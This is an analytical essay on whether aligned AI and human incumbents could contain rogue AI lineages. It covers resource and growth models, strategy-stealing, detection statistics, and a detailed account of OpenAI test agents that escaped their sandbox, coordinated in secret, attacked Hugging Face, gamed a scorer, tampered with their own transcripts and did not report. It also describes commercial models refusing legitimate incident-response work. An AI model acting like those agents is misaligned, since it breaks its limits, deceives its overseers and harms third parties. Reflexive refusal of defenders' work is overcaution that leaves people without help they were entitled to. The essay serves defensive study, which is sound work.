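Even a real majority of aligned AIs might lose, because a rogue AI can choose when and how to strike and would choose a method that favours the attacker. Bengio's chief example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release at once, leaving the defenders to search for a cure while people die. Human armies rarely use such weapons, partly because they could infect their own side. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have that worry. If one of 100 equally powerful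 agents goes rogue, it wins if stopping its attack takes more than 99 times the resources the attack uses.

This seems the strongest of Bengio's objections, because it would apply even if every defender were perfectly aligned. But it depends on the rogue having both the ability and a reason to kill on that scale. A lineage that mainly wants servers and money has less to gain from mass killing, and an alliance of AI systems might contain it quite well. However, Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* points out that once a recipe for a dangerous AI is widely available, one or a few genocidal people are enough to give an AI that reason.

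Bengio still wants defensive AI. He would restrict access to the most capable systems until developers can show they are safe, and have a neutral international organisation build a safe system that could help fight rogues. He and LeCun agree that good AI should oppose bad AI, but disagree about who should have the good AI. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio suggests that the path to safe agents may start with AI that is not an agent. Such a system could assess whether a customer looked like a rogue copy, but people or other software would have to act on its answer. By January 2026, his outlook had become more optimistic, according to Fortune (2026).

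### What humans could offer

Hendrycks thinks the AI Leviathan he proposes must depend on humans in some way, because an alliance of AI systems that no longer needed people could turn against them. But he is unsure that humans would have enough to offer. People cooperate with each other because they expect something in return, but they seldom cooperate with ravens, and very advanced AI systems might see as little to gain from people. Bengio makes the related point that bargains between countries or people hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

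Unequal partnerships exist in nature. Hendrycks gives the example of corals, which provide shelter and raw materials to the algae living inside them and receive as much as 90% of the organic matter the algae make. People could try to create a similar dependence by designing AI systems that can't reproduce, or even function properly, unless humans are doing well. But a system that escaped this dependence could grow faster than one that didn't, so Hendrycks expects selection to work against the dependence. He thinks the approach might help for a while, until people have a better idea of what to do. His later textbook, the AI Safety Book, still says the relationship must be symbiotic and adds that it must be transparent, or humans risk losing control.

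For now, people have plenty to offer AI systems, because they own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which models to copy. Cowen expects this to push AI systems towards pleasing their users for some time. An aligned enforcer would need nothing in return, as long as it stays aligned. Hendrycks's doubt therefore applies mainly to a later alliance whose members take part for their own reasons and could run the data centres without human help.

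## How large is the incumbents' resource advantage, and would it last?

A rogue lineage that starts as one copy on one rented server has almost nothing, while the incumbents own nearly all of the world's AI hardware. Researchers can estimate this gap fairly well for computing power and more roughly for money. Whether the gap lasts depends on how fast each side grows.

### What each side has

The research organisation Epoch AI measures AI computing power in *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing their peak speed on one common kind of calculation, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which matters little when one side has thousands of times as much computing power as the other.

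Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In METR's threat model, a rogue population becomes dangerous at about 10,000 H100s, which was one in 2,000 of the chips sold by then. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. That would bring the stock to around 60 million by now, and 10,000 H100s would be about one in 6,000.

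The largest AI developers use much of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% range) | Multiple of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 174 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 158 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 119 |
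| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 100 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 62 |

Even so, with 10,000 H100s the lineage could run some 2,000 copies of a model the size of GLM-4.7, each handling several tasks at once. Each copy would need about five H100s just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter.

The totals also overstate the computing power available for defence, because most of the incumbents' chips are used to serve customers, train models or select advertisements. They would help against a rogue lineage only if their owners diverted them. But diverting even 0.1% of the 60 million H100-equivalents would provide 60,000, six times what the rogue has.

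The gap in money is similar. Renting 10,000 GPUs costs about $175 million a year at $2 an hour each, the top of the price range that Air and colleagues give for the older A100. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, nearly 300 times as much.

Legal access to data centres gives the incumbents a smaller advantage than the concentration of ownership suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If these five companies checked their customers well, a rogue lineage would lose access to most of the supply. However, the other 29% came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and some small rental firms ask for little or no identification. The lineage would need less than 0.2% of that to reach METR's scale. The estimates also cover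 only dedicated AI chips, so they exclude household devices like those Zhou and Freeman tested.

Having more computing power mostly means having more skilled labour, since AI systems do more and more of the skilled work. The incumbents also have people, including technicians who can disconnect machines in a data centre by hand. A rogue lineage would have to hire people under a false name or trick them into helping.

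The incumbents should have better models too. A rogue version of one of the strongest systems would have to steal its own weights or recreate them, and Air and colleagues add that it may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. Training a competitive model from scratch would be harder still. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. That is tens of thousands of H100-equivalents per run, for a model that dates from 2023. A rogue lineage with 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably depend on open models and stay some months behind the leaders, but it would get each improvement without paying to develop it.

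### How shares change

If the rogue side's resources grow at a rate g_r and the incumbents' at a rate g_a, then after t years each side has its starting amount multiplied by e^(g_r t) or e^(g_a t). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of rogue to incumbent resources, ρ (rho):

ρ(t) = ρ(0) × e^((g_r − g_a)t)

Only the difference between the two rates matters. Setting ρ to 1 and solving for t gives the time until the two sides are equal:

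t = ln(1 / ρ(0)) / (g_r − g_a)

If the starting ratio is 1 in 10,000, the numerator is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The growth rates are continuous, so if the incumbents' stock triples every year, g_a is ln(3), or about 1.1.

| g_r − g_a (per year) | Yearly growth of rogue resources, if incumbents triple | Time until ρ = 5% | Time until parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | doubling every month | 10 months | 15 months |
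| 2 | 22-fold | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 4.9-fold | 12 years | 18 years |
| 0 | 3-fold | never | never |
| −0.5 | 1.8-fold | never | never |

The third column matters because ρ is also the fraction of their resources that the incumbents must commit to match the rogue side, equal to s / (1 − s) in Hendrycks's alliance. The incumbents would notice this drain on their resources long before the rogue side had as many as they did.

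In the last row, the ratio falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1.5 million after ten years, but the rogue population is still growing. A lineage that starts with 6,000 H100s, about 1 in 10,000 of the present stock, would have some 120,000 after five years at that row's g_r, far above METR's danger level. Outgrowing a rogue lineage therefore prevents it from taking over by sheer size, but containing it requires g_r to be zero or less, whatever the incumbents are doing.

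Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, break the rogue growth rate into parts that defenders can influence. In their simplest model,

g_r = (κq − μ) / τ

where τ is the length of one attempt to add new copies, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of copies a success adds, and μ (mu) is the share of existing copies lost in the same period. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ.

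Suppose each copy makes one replication attempt a week, 6% of attempts succeed, and each success adds one copy. If defenders remove 10% of the copies every week, the population shrinks by about 4% a week and halves every 17 weeks. If they remove only 4%, it grows by 2% a week, or about 2.8-fold a year, which almost keeps pace with the yearly tripling of the world's AI hardware. If they remove 2%, a lineage that starts with 1/10,000 of the incumbents' resources would reach parity in a little over nine years. Small changes in the removal rate therefore determine which row of the table applies.

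Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that a population of cooperating copies can have a critical size, below which it dies out and above which it grows, even if no single copy becomes more capable. This can happen because copies that share discoveries and divide up the work may succeed more often as their number grows, which raises q. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. If rogue AI behaves like this, incumbents gain a great deal by acting early, and a test in which a handful of agents fails to spread is only weak evidence that ten thousand would also fail.

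Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory. It assumes that the rogue population never runs out of machines to take over and that it loses a constant share of its members, although a larger population should be easier to notice. Both assumptions make unlimited growth look easier than it would be. A few factories make the world's AI chips and sell them mostly to the incumbents, so a rogue lineage can gain share only by renting or stealing machines, and it would get the badly guarded ones first. The parity times in the table are best read as the earliest possible dates at each rate.

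The incumbents' growth could slow as well. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, with no guarantee of rapid growth after 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the power capacity of AI data centres will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031, a growth rate of about 0.5 a year. Computing power would grow faster than that, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If g_a fell from 1.1 to 0.7 while a rogue lineage kept growing 4.9-fold a year, parity would come after 10 years instead of 18. A slowdown would affect a lineage that buys its computing power about as much as everyone else, but would have less effect on one that runs on machines people already own.

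### Starving a rogue lineage

One way the incumbents can lower g_r is to underbid rogue copies they haven't found, which reduces the copies' income. If a programming job needs $20 of rented computing, and human review and refused work add 20% to an aligned agent's costs, the agent can bid $24. A rogue copy skips the review, but it has to buy false identities, replace the accounts it loses, and accept lower pay from customers who can't check its record. If all this adds 50%, it can't bid below $30, and it loses every job that goes to the lowest bidder.

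Nobody has to organise this, since aligned agents competing for ordinary work will do it anyway. But it works only if the constraints cost aligned agents less than hiding costs rogue ones. If review and refusals added 60% to its costs, the aligned agent would have to charge $32 and the rogue copy would win the job. Cheaper oversight therefore helps defend against rogue AI as well as being good for business. Researchers have not measured either cost in a real market, so the percentages here are illustrative.

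Underselling also fails if the rogue copy has stolen its computing power. It then pays only the $10 for hiding, and no honest bidder who pays for servers can match that.

Companies can also refuse to deal with suspicious customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, scams and fraud. Where appropriate, it shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. This is good evidence that a developer can find and cut off people who misuse a model it hosts, but weaker evidence about a rogue lineage running an open model, which has no account with the developer. Such a lineage still needs someone to rent it a server or convert its cryptocurrency, so the companies that provide those services would have to refuse it, and a single provider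 that doesn't can keep many copies running.

Finally, the incumbents can fix the software flaws through which rogue copies get in. In the earlier example, 6% of attempts succeed and defenders remove 4% of the copies each week. If patches halved the success rate to 3%, the population would shrink instead of growing, even with the removal rate still at 4%. Patches work against every lineage at once, including those nobody has noticed. However, many owners of cheap television boxes will never install them.

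### Income from crime

Aligned AI can't stop a rogue AI's crimes by underselling it, because victims of fraud or blackmail aren't choosing the cheapest offer. Aligned systems won't commit fraud, so a rogue lineage's only competitors in fraud are human criminals and other rogue AI. Denying it customers helps only if that means protecting its victims. For example, a company's aligned AI could phone a supplier to confirm new bank details before paying an invoice.

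Denying hosting and payment services works better, because stolen money is of little use to a rogue lineage until it buys computing power. A fraudster can target millions of people, but only a limited number of companies rent out powerful GPUs. Still, a lineage with plenty of money can pay people to open accounts, set up front companies or buy chips in shops. It can also steal computing power, as criminals do when they break into other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency (*cryptojacking*). Of these measures, only fixing software flaws makes this kind of theft harder.

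Crime alone, though, would be unlikely to bring a lineage level with the incumbents. A lineage that made $1 billion a year from fraud and spent it all renting GPUs at $2 an hour each could run about 57,000 of them. That is nearly six times METR's danger level, but only about a thousandth of the present stock. Renting the equivalent of the whole stock would cost more than $1 trillion a year. Crime could still make a lineage dangerous and very hard to starve of resources.

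### What aligned systems give up

In the starvation measures, constraint cost raises the price of a job. It also slows growth directly, because resources an aligned system spends on people can't be used to make more aligned systems. Suppose both sides could grow at a rate of 1.5 a year by reinvesting everything. If a rogue lineage does so while incumbents reinvest two-thirds and spend the rest on hospitals, schools and entertainment, the incumbents grow at only 1.0. A rogue lineage that started with one ten-thousandth of the incumbents' resources would then match them in about 18 years. To keep their share, the incumbents would need a return on each reinvested dollar 50% higher than the rogue's. They might well get one, since they can sign contracts, borrow money and build in the open.

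In Lo and Zhao's model (*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026), an aligned AI spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. They ask when selection would still favour the aligned system. Benefits to humanity as a whole don't help the aligned lineage compete, because its rivals share them. The way people respond to failures can help it, however. Copies in one lineage often share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can bring down many at once, and people may then choose to restore the systems that have served them well.

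A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose self-directed systems triple in each normal generation and aligned ones only double, but in one generation out of ten a shared fault strikes. It wipes out all but one in 1,000 of the self-directed systems, while people restore 80% of the aligned ones. Over many generations, growth compounds, so the average factor per generation is

- 3^0.9 × 0.001^0.1 = 1.35 for the self-directed systems
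- 2^0.9 × 0.8^0.1 = 1.82 for the aligned systems

The aligned systems grow more slowly nine times out of ten, but they win in the long run. However, if the self-directed systems learn to restore half of their copies after a fault, their growth factor rises to 2.51 and they win easily.

Lo and Zhao find two such limits. Selection favours no alignment at all if people are too bad at judging which systems deserve restoring, or if AI systems can restore themselves well enough without people. They expect both problems to get worse over time. Lineages can invest in restoring themselves, and a growing AI population leaves less human help for each system. Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who skip it still share the benefits, so fewer may bother.

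Lo and Zhao haven't fitted their mathematical model to data on real AI systems. Applied to rogue lineages, it suggests that the incumbents have an advantage that figures on computing power don't include. If a software update breaks an aligned system, its developer repairs it while customers wait, whereas a hidden lineage has to recover by itself. But Guan and colleagues' worm showed that recovery doesn't always need human help.

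### Can aligned AI copy the rogue's strategy?

If aligned systems could do everything a rogue system does to gain resources, the two would grow at the same rate and the incumbents would keep their share. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) states this idea more exactly. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people has a matching strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources such as money or computing power that their owner can later use for almost any purpose. "Stealing" here means copying, as when a company copies a rival's business plan.

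Christiano took the underlying argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. These people can be divided into 99 groups, each as strong as the unaligned AI. If each group can do whatever the unaligned AI does, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people keep 99%. In the growth equation, g_r − g_a is then zero and ρ stays constant.

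Christiano uses the assumption mainly to see where it might fail. The most basic exception is that people might not know how to align AI as capable as the unaligned kind, in which case they can't delegate the job of copying its strategy. Even if some people know how, others may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea, which increases the share of resources that unaligned AI controls.

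People also care a lot about the near future, while an unaligned AI might save everything for later. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage and leave the basic dynamics unchanged. In the equation, a one-time advantage multiplies ρ once, whereas a lasting one raises the growth difference, g_r − g_a. A one-time advantage that made ρ ten times larger would still bring parity forward by 4.6 years at a growth difference of 0.5.

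Other exceptions come from what people need and how they behave. People need air, food and protection from disease, so an unaligned AI can threaten them with wars and pandemics that would harm the AI much less. Christiano answers that, in the worst case, aligned AI could keep people safe, perhaps as software, until the conflict ended, but few people would call that a successful defence. People can also be talked into bad decisions. And 99 groups may quarrel when they should act together, while the copies in one lineage may find it easier to agree.

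The engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on Christiano's essay. Users make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it, so an aligned AI that defers to them will do worse than an unaligned rival that just picks the best plan. Christiano replied that users needn't give an instruction as narrow as "start a car company". They could tell the AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of that money, which leaves the AI free to find the best way.

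Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes when arguing that such an AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano answered that he meant what users would want after careful thought, and that the AI would rely on an even smarter AI's judgement about which resources are worth having. They didn't settle the matter, which directly affects the enforcers. If a human must understand and approve every move, the enforcers will be slow. If a human only sets the goal, the enforcers' good behaviour depends much more on whether they have understood that goal.

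Some critics think the assumption fails because the weaker side can hide and strike first. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources might try to kill or disable everyone else in a single attack. People could likewise destroy the AI with overwhelming force, but only if they knew that it existed and where it was. Christiano's defenders reply that his essay discusses this kind of conflict. Even so, a secret first strike breaks the symmetry that Taylor's argument depends on, and a calculation based on growth rates can't account for it, because some attacks succeed without a large share of resources.

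### Values that favour growth

Christiano compares people with an AI that wants resources for some further purpose. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a rival that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. He called such value systems "locust-like", a label he came to regret. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to save raw materials for later, just as people do. A locust-like AI might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. If people copied that strategy, they would have nothing left to enjoy.

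Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary wasteful competition, such as an arms race that both sides would prefer to avoid. Rivals in an arms race can agree to stop if they trust each other, but no agreement would satisfy a locust-like AI, because it wants rapid growth. He also lists milder disadvantages of having good values. People with moral limits won't lie or steal to win, they spend effort making sure their successors share their values, and they stop to think before doing something that might cause great suffering.

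Carlsmith admits that he picked the hardest case. Some possible values will be better suited to competition than human values, but there is no guarantee that a rival with such values will appear. However, he also describes a gradual pressure toward locust-like values, since systems that come to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge. Selection could therefore push a rogue lineage toward those values even if its first copy only wanted to finish a task.

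How much damage a faster-growing rival does depends on whether the incumbents can hold on to what they already have. If they can, the rival gains only unclaimed resources. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space warfare, and their confidence surprises him. On Earth there are few unclaimed data centres, so a lineage has to buy, rent or steal from someone to grow. This gives the incumbents a chance to stop it that they might not have in an empty galaxy.

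Carlsmith proposes preventing locust-like systems from arising, or at least from growing large enough to compete. This could require strict limits on who may build or copy AI systems, which he finds frightening. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and power, and might use that power to stifle growth and experiment or to set up a tyranny. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such control.

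## How would rogue AI be found?

A rogue AI has to run on somebody's machine, and its activity there leaves records. A cloud provider may have its bills, an exchange may have its payment history, and a hacked company may have a log of its failed logins. Most of these records look like those of ordinary customers, and usually nobody has all of them.

### The traces a lineage leaves

The use of computing power is the hardest trace for a rogue AI to avoid leaving. A cloud provider knows which customers keep several GPUs busy day and night, and who pays for them. It usually can't see what the GPUs are computing, because customers' data is private. Many honest customers also run the same open models that a rogue lineage would use. A careful lineage could rent a little from each of many providers, much as rogue agents spread over many hidden clusters in METR's threat model. On a hijacked machine,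 only the owner is likely to notice anything, perhaps a slowdown or a higher electricity bill.

Banks, exchanges and freelancing sites see payments. Many cryptocurrencies also publish every transaction, so anyone can follow the money from account to account, even without knowing who owns the accounts. A lineage can leave less of a trail by using middlemen, who take a share, or by stealing its computing power. But stealing it means breaking into machines, and failed break-ins leave records too. A lineage that needs about 17 tries for each new copy, as in the earlier estimate, would leave many failed attempts in its targets' logs, though someone would have to read the logs to notice them.

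Internet providers and company security teams can see where data goes and how much is sent, though encryption usually hides the contents. The weights of a model the size of GLM-4.7 take up about 358 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing someone copying them out. Downloading an open model from a public website attracts no such attention. Everyday commands are even easier to hide among normal traffic. The AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 sent their commands through ordinary public services, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), so an alarm triggered by disreputable web addresses would not have gone off.

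People may notice a rogue AI too. A customer may wonder why a freelancer never appears on video, and someone paid to open a bank account may get nervous and call the police. A lineage can keep such contact short and routine, or avoid it and give up the income and help that people provide.

Hiding usually slows a lineage's growth. In the earlier example, the population adds 6% a week and loses 4%. If the copies make half as many attempts to spread so that they attract less attention, they add only 3%, and the population shrinks unless the removal rate also falls below 3%. So monitoring can help even when it finds nothing, provided that the copies expect it.

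### The problem of false alarms

Suppose 10 million AI agents are running and 100 of them are rogue. A detector that catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 99 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. This happens even with a very accurate detector because rogue agents are so rare. Statisticians call it the *base-rate problem*.

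The same result follows from the odds. Before any check, the odds that a given agent is rogue are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies those odds by

(chance of flagging a rogue agent) / (chance of flagging an honest one) = 0.99 / 0.001 = 990

which brings them to about 1 to 101. If a second check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, another alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, to almost 10 to 1.

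| Method | Rogue agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |
| A decoy that catches 20% of rogue agents and one honest agent in a million | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The second check lets only one more rogue agent through. It needs to examine only the 10,099 agents that the first check flagged, so it can be much slower and more expensive.

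A second check adds little unless it is independent of the first. If the first check flags customers who run GPUs all night and pay in cryptocurrency, a second check that looks at the same habits will flag many of the same honest people. Asking for proof of identity would add new evidence. A second AI monitor may not add much, because monitors built on similar models can make the same mistakes.

Another method is to plant a decoy, such as a fake password, where an intruder would look. Honest users have no reason to try it. In the example, the decoy misses most of the rogue agents, but two-thirds of its alarms are real, so a small team could investigate all of them. When rogue agents are this rare, reducing false alarms is often more useful than catching a few more of them.

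These figures describe a single sweep. If the detector ran every day and made new mistakes each time, it would raise about 3.65 million false alarms a year. If the same honest customers set it off every time, enforcers could clear them once and ignore later alarms, but any rogue agent that got itself cleared would then be safe.

Repeated sweeps also select for copies that are hard to detect. The first check in the example misses one of the 100 rogue agents. If it misses that agent because of a trait its copies inherit, and the number of agents doubles every month, there will be more than 100 again after seven months. The detector might then miss nearly all of them.

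### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The break-in is also the best real test so far of whether anyone would notice such an attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure their full hacking ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each one cut off from the others and from the open internet. Most of those that later took part in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. About 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

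The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Coordinators handed out work, and agents could veto each other's plans. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, which then directed many of the others.

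Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some of them thought that Hugging Face might hold useful clues. On 11 July one agent found a way to read private files there, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They took passwords and private code, and gained administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests.

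OpenAI's account gives this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm reported agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' logins and rebuilt it |
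| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and started a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI had attacked it | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests |
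| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly on 21 July |

### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI might have caught the attack much earlier by having an AI system monitor the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The agents wrote openly about cheating and about going beyond their task. OpenAI already had this kind of monitoring, but had mostly used it on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research runs such as these tests. OpenAI says the system it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

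This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Staff who investigated the 27 June alarm knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp how important this was, even after the service crashed a week later.

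False alarms were probably not the main difficulty. If OpenAI had launched 50,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board would have been 2.4% of them, far more than the one in 100,000 in the earlier example. The same detector would have produced about 1,190 true alarms and 50 false ones. OpenAI's staff saw real alarms and decided to let the test continue. The company now expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This makes it harder to dismiss a real alarm, but every false one that takes longer than that to explain will now interrupt research.

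The agents didn't help either. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Brin's proposal to reward AI systems for reporting each other might have changed this, but each agent wanted to pass its tests and the others were helping it do so. One agent did plan to email a real person from an account it had broken into, which might have given the attack away, but another agent vetoed the plan as "social engineering" and the first obeyed.

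### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack before OpenAI did. The language models Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts picked out a set of related signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first read its private files. That is much faster than the ten-day median Air and colleagues cite.

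Detection was still slow compared with the attack. About 44% of the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed happened on a single day, Saturday 11 July. Several of its security tools raised warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nothing connected them in time or gave them a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

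Hugging Face also had some luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but they don't know what. The attack had already slowed a great deal by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out, so it is hard to say how well the company would have coped with the full group.

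Hugging Face knew an AI was attacking it but did not know whose. OpenAI could find out what its own agents had been doing, but for a week it didn't connect them with the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI found some Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

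This match worked like the independent second check in the earlier calculation. An odd pattern on OpenAI's network and a stolen password at Hugging Face could each have had many causes, but the same stolen passwords appearing in both investigations was unlikely to be a coincidence. If companies routinely compared such evidence, they could find such matches within hours. They would need to agree on how to share it without exposing customers' data or more passwords.

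### AI investigators

Hugging Face needed AI to understand the attack as well as to detect it. Its reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions, and much of the evidence came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it retrieved these logs while trying to stop the intrusion. A more careful attacker might have deleted them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, and the company had to decode much of the rest.

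The first AI models that Hugging Face tried for this work refused to do it. They were commercial models with safeguards against helping hackers, and the company had to show them thousands of real attack commands to understand an attack. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The attacking agents had no such limits because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test.

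Accounts differ on whose models refused. Hugging Face's first statement named no companies. Open Source For You (2026) reports that both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused, while noze's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline mentions only Anthropic's models. OpenAI's safeguards did hinder a separate investigation by Wijk and colleagues until the company lifted them.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Zhou and Freeman's tests. It ran the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send stolen passwords elsewhere, and did in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Companies can also give trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the attack. But a defender who has to apply during an attack loses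 time, and a company that approves applicants too quickly may approve an attacker.

The independent investigators had even more to read. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and many ran to millions of *tokens* (the short pieces of text that language models process). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

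Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done the work in that time without AI, but that the AI agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI investigators also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI that reviewed the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Since about 5% of the attackers ran the same model as the investigators, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the AI investigators had deliberately misled them, although they found no sign of it.

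Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents had experimented with altering the records of their own actions. An AI search found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. But the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the 99% detection rate in the earlier example may be too optimistic for a task like this. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

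People can still test AI investigators' work by checking a small part of it in another way. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. A check like this can reveal whether a large part of the evidence is missing, and it doesn't require anyone to read millions of words.

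### Did a copy get out?

OpenAI reports that the agents took passwords, code and datasets from other companies. It reports no case of model weights leaving its machines, but doesn't say outright that none did. As far as the published evidence goes, the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout and controlled other companies' machines from there. The models left small programs on Hugging Face's servers to carry out their commands, but no copies of themselves.

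OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by shutting down its own runs, but even this took time. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model or its close relatives. On 29 July they found and shut down another version, which had been getting little use. If a company can overlook a model running on its own machines for six days during an emergency, a single copy that does little on somebody else's server could last much longer.

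The incident is much weaker evidence of how enforcers would find a lineage living on its own. The agents never had to rent a server or earn money, so they left none of the traces of paying for computing power. OpenAI could read their reasoning afterwards, but nobody outside a rogue lineage would have access to its chain of thought. Although the agents tried hard to fool an automated scorer, OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide from people. A lineage trying to survive would also have good reason to avoid crashing the service it depended on.

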